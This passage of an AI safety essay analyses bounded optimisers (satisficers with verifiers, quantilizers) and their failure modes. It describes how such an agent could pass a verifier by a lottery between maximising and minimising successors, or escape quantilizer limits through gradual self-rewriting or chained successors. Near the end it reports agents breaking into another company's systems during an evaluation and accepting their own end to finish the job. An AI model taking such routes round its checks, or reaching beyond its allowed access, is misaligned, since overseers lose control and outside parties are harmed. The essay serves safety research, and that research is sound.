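2. A verifier reads the designer's reasoning and either approves the satisficer or vetoes it. The verifier wants v to be high and gives u a very small weight, w. It imagines that someone will release it into the world later, so it cares whether the satisficer would make its own work easier or harder.
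3. If the verifier approves, the satisficer receives u and starts work.

The designer does not want to write an agent that increases v, and the verifier will veto one that decreases it. Since v could be almost anything, the satisficer has to leave almost everything roughly as it was. Armstrong described the intended result as "poor allies and weak enemies".

The weight w gives the verifier a reason to approve anything, and it also determines how much harm the verifier will allow. Suppose that for one v the satisficer would raise u by 1 and change v by d. The designer's score then changes by 1 − d and the verifier's by w + d. The verifier approves if d is at least −w, and the designer's score rises as d falls, so a designer that knew v would aim for d = −w. If w is 0.001, v falls by 0.001.

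Jessica Taylor, who later proposed the quantilizer, raised two objections in the comments, one of which was that a satisficer might destroy what people care about without changing any v if none of the goals the designer considers resembles human values. Armstrong replied that destroying human values on a large scale means destroying or neutralising humans, which would leave a future maximiser of almost any v with less opposition. The verifier would therefore count the destruction as a large effect, even if no v mentioned people.

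Taylor's other objection, which depends on a successor, is harder to answer. The satisficer could draw a goal at random from a list that contains each v and its opposite, −v, add a little weight on u, and let an agent with that combined goal take over the world. By adjusting the odds, it could keep the expected value of almost every v the same as if it had done nothing. The verifier would have no reason to object, even though an agent with values unlike ours would almost certainly control the world. The doubly bounded satisficer has the same weakness, because it can toss a coin to choose between a maximiser and a minimiser.

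Taylor had earlier suggested adding a second verifier, whose goal is a low v and which could also veto. This would block any satisficer that noticeably changed the expected value of v in either direction, but the lottery changes almost none of these expected values, so it would pass both verifiers. She thought a design like Armstrong's might still do useful things conservatively if the list of goals gave human values a reasonable probability. The designers would then need to know roughly how to describe human values, which Armstrong had hoped to avoid.

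The verifier also decides only once, before the satisficer exists. If it can't predict which successors the satisficer will build, its approval has the same weakness as the near-optimiser's standard, which is applied only once, in advance, to the whole future.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer restricts how unusual an agent's choices can be. Its designers start with a trusted probability distribution D over acts, such as how likely a person in the agent's position would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the acts by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked acts whose probabilities under D add up to q, and draws one of them at random in proportion to D. If q is 0.1, it draws from the best 10% of what a person might do. If q is 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it gets closer to maximising over the acts that D includes.

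MIRI describes the quantilizer as a formalisation of satisficing, although it has no fixed target. Its standard depends on the other options available, as a near-optimiser's does. Unlike a near-optimiser's definition, a quantilizer's includes a tie-breaking rule.

The acts that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q under D. It divides their probabilities by q so that they add up to 1, and gives every other act a probability of zero. (An act on the boundary gets whatever is left over.) If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking act *a*, then

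Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that an act does, where c is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all acts gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D)/q

With a q of 0.1, the agent does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the trusted distribution, and with a q of 0.01, at most 100 times as much. The inequality holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, so the designers don't have to know what c is.

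No rule with this guarantee gets more expected utility than a quantilizer. If a rule gave some act *a* a probability above D(a)/q, the guarantee would fail for a harm that only *a* causes. So each act can have a probability of at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most utility within that limit by giving the maximum probability to the best act, then to the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

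For a single decision, the guarantee still holds if the agent can modify itself. The harm c(a) can include everything that follows from an act, including whatever a successor does if the act is to install one. MIRI similarly argues that delegating to a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If D gives a very low probability to handing over to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however much expected utility it would bring.

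Suppose a person in the agent's position would carry out some harmful rewriting one time in a million, and q is 0.01. The agent then carries it out at most one time in 10,000. If the rewriting creates a maximiser of U, it probably ranks among the best acts, so the agent will do it exactly that often. Over 1,000 independent choices, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

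The corresponding chance for the person is about 0.1%. The quantilizer's chance exceeds 50% after roughly 6,900 choices, which would take under two hours at one choice per second.

### Many small choices

These figures assume that a single act does all the harm. An agent that builds a successor gradually can avoid the limit entirely. Suppose it writes a program one bit at a time, D gives 0 and 1 equal probability each time, and q is 0.5. The agent can then always write whichever bit has the higher expected utility. If it correctly predicts its later choices, after 1,000 bits it will have written the 1,000-bit program it ranks highest. D would have produced that program about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts, even though each bit had a probability of one half. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

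The agent could instead draw a whole policy at the start. With a q of 0.5, it would then be at most twice as likely to write any given program as it would be under D. But this does little to prevent the harmful rewriting in the earlier example. Under D, the chance of that rewriting happening at some point in 1,000 choices is about 0.1%, and with a q of 0.01 the agent's chance can be 100 times that, or about 10%. Drawing a whole policy protects against dangerous combinations of acts, but not against a single dangerous act that the agent has many chances to take. It also limits the agent's performance, because a policy from the better half of what a person might do over 1,000 choices may be only slightly better than the person's average.

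### Must a quantilizer's successor be a quantilizer?

A quantilizer's rule doesn't require it to preserve its own code. It can install any successor that has some probability under its base distribution D, and it has no preference for a copy of itself. Suppose that 1% of the probability in D falls on rewrites that all have a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 draws only from that 1%, so it always rewrites itself. A satisficer whose tie-breaking rule favours its existing code would be more stable.

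A quantilizer can also lose its caution by installing other quantilizers. If each successor treats its predecessor's behaviour as the trusted distribution, the second agent draws from the best 10% of the best 10%, which is the best 1% of the original D. The sixth agent draws from the best millionth, and may be certain to carry out the harmful rewriting. Designers could cause this by accident if they trained each version on a record of the previous version's behaviour. A successor that used the original D as its trusted distribution would keep the original limit on each choice.

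All of this depends on D. People rarely build powerful optimisers, but if D describes what engineers do at a company that trains AI systems, starting one may be routine. When q is 0.01, an act that has a 1% probability under D can be chosen with probability 1.

A quantilizer can also be unsafe even when D is harmless on average. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides an agent's true performance into the part its utility function measures and a hidden part it doesn't. If the hidden part has an upper limit, the quantilizer offers the best guarantee. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, it may offer none. Suppose half of the acts in D do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good. The average is zero, but a quantilizer might draw only from the harmful half.

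Carey also tested small quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a program learned to make a simulated one-legged robot lean forward and fall over, because the score measured leaning instead of travelling. The quantilizers beat the programs that maximised the flawed score in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of people, one quantilizer did substantially better with the one-legged robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. None of these agents could modify itself. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

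### Language models with bounded targets

The agents in these proposals are mostly mathematical, but people can now give a language model a target in plain words and test whether it stops once it reaches the target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played ten 100-step episodes of each task.

In the simplest task, the model has to keep a randomly changing quantity close to a target. At each step, it chooses a whole number, zero or more, to add to the quantity. It earns one point for each unit it adds, but when the quantity is more than 10 away from the target, it loses ten points for every unit of distance from the target. The model sees the reward and the penalty separately, along with the episode's full history. Both models mostly succeeded, and their rare failures didn't escalate.

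A second task had two such quantities, independent of each other and each with its own target. Both models often handled the two quantities well for a while, then pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then added to the second at almost every step, whether or not it needed more. That quantity finished 227 above its target of 100. In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, the same model kept increasing the amount it added to one quantity, from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99. That quantity finished 10,978 above its target, while the other finished 3 above.

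The model in that run wasn't maximising its rewards, although its behaviour looks like runaway maximisation. At step 99 it earned 325 points for what it added and lost nearly 110,000 for being so far above the target. A competent maximiser of the total would have stopped long before. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the model may be continuing the pattern of its own recent answers. They present their results as evidence about behaviour, not its mechanism. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta go further in a forum account of the same work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suggesting that the underlying mechanisms still seem biased towards unbounded, single-objective behaviour. The experiments don't establish that bias. The paper also doesn't show how common the failures are, because it prints selected runs and gives no overall failure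 rates.

Overshooting a target is different from rewriting a decision rule, and the models in these tasks had no way to rewrite theirs. They could only return numbers, and couldn't change their instructions or code or appoint another model to play for them. Their earlier answers did influence their later ones, but in the model of Everitt and colleagues this is a single policy responding to a longer history. The experiments test an assumption of the theoretical arguments, that a system follows a bounded target at all. To test the arguments themselves, an experimenter would also have to offer the system a successor or the power to edit its own instructions, and see which of the acceptable options it took.

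### Do current models stop when they have done enough?

Jemal Young was more optimistic about current models in a February 2026 forum question, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* Young considered them satisficers because they finish a task without trying to become ever more certain that they have finished it. Young saw no empirical support so far for the idea that a model would become a maximiser to reduce its uncertainty, and thought that training on open-ended tasks, or with rewards that have no upper limit, was more likely to produce open-ended goals.

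This is better evidence against a bounded-utility maximiser than against Armstrong's satisficer. A bounded-utility maximiser would keep counting its paperclips rather than stop after one count. But Armstrong's satisficer doesn't need to reduce its uncertainty, so it could also stop after one count, and a record of stopping after ordinary tasks is weak evidence about what a model would do if it could rewrite itself.

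One person who replied objected that a goal such as being helpful has no natural stopping point. Young answered that developers already train models to be helpful, and these models "stop just fine". The critic then argued that models stop mostly because their abilities are limited, for example because they lose track of long contexts, and that a more capable model with the same values would go on to maximise. Neither argument shows what a more capable model would do.

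Stopping when a task is done also doesn't guarantee that an agent will use modest means to finish it. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, even though passing an evaluation is a limited goal. Some of the agents accepted their own permanent end to get the job done, and Young concluded in a later comment that models can care more about accomplishing a goal than about surviving.

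Another reply to Young's question disputes the assumption that satisficers are indifferent between acceptable options. On this view, a mind with no preference at all between two options would be very unusual, because there is nearly always some slight reason to favour one. If so, a trained system that accepts anything above a target won't choose among the acceptable options at random or take the first one it finds. It will use its slight preferences to break ties, including when it chooses its successor.
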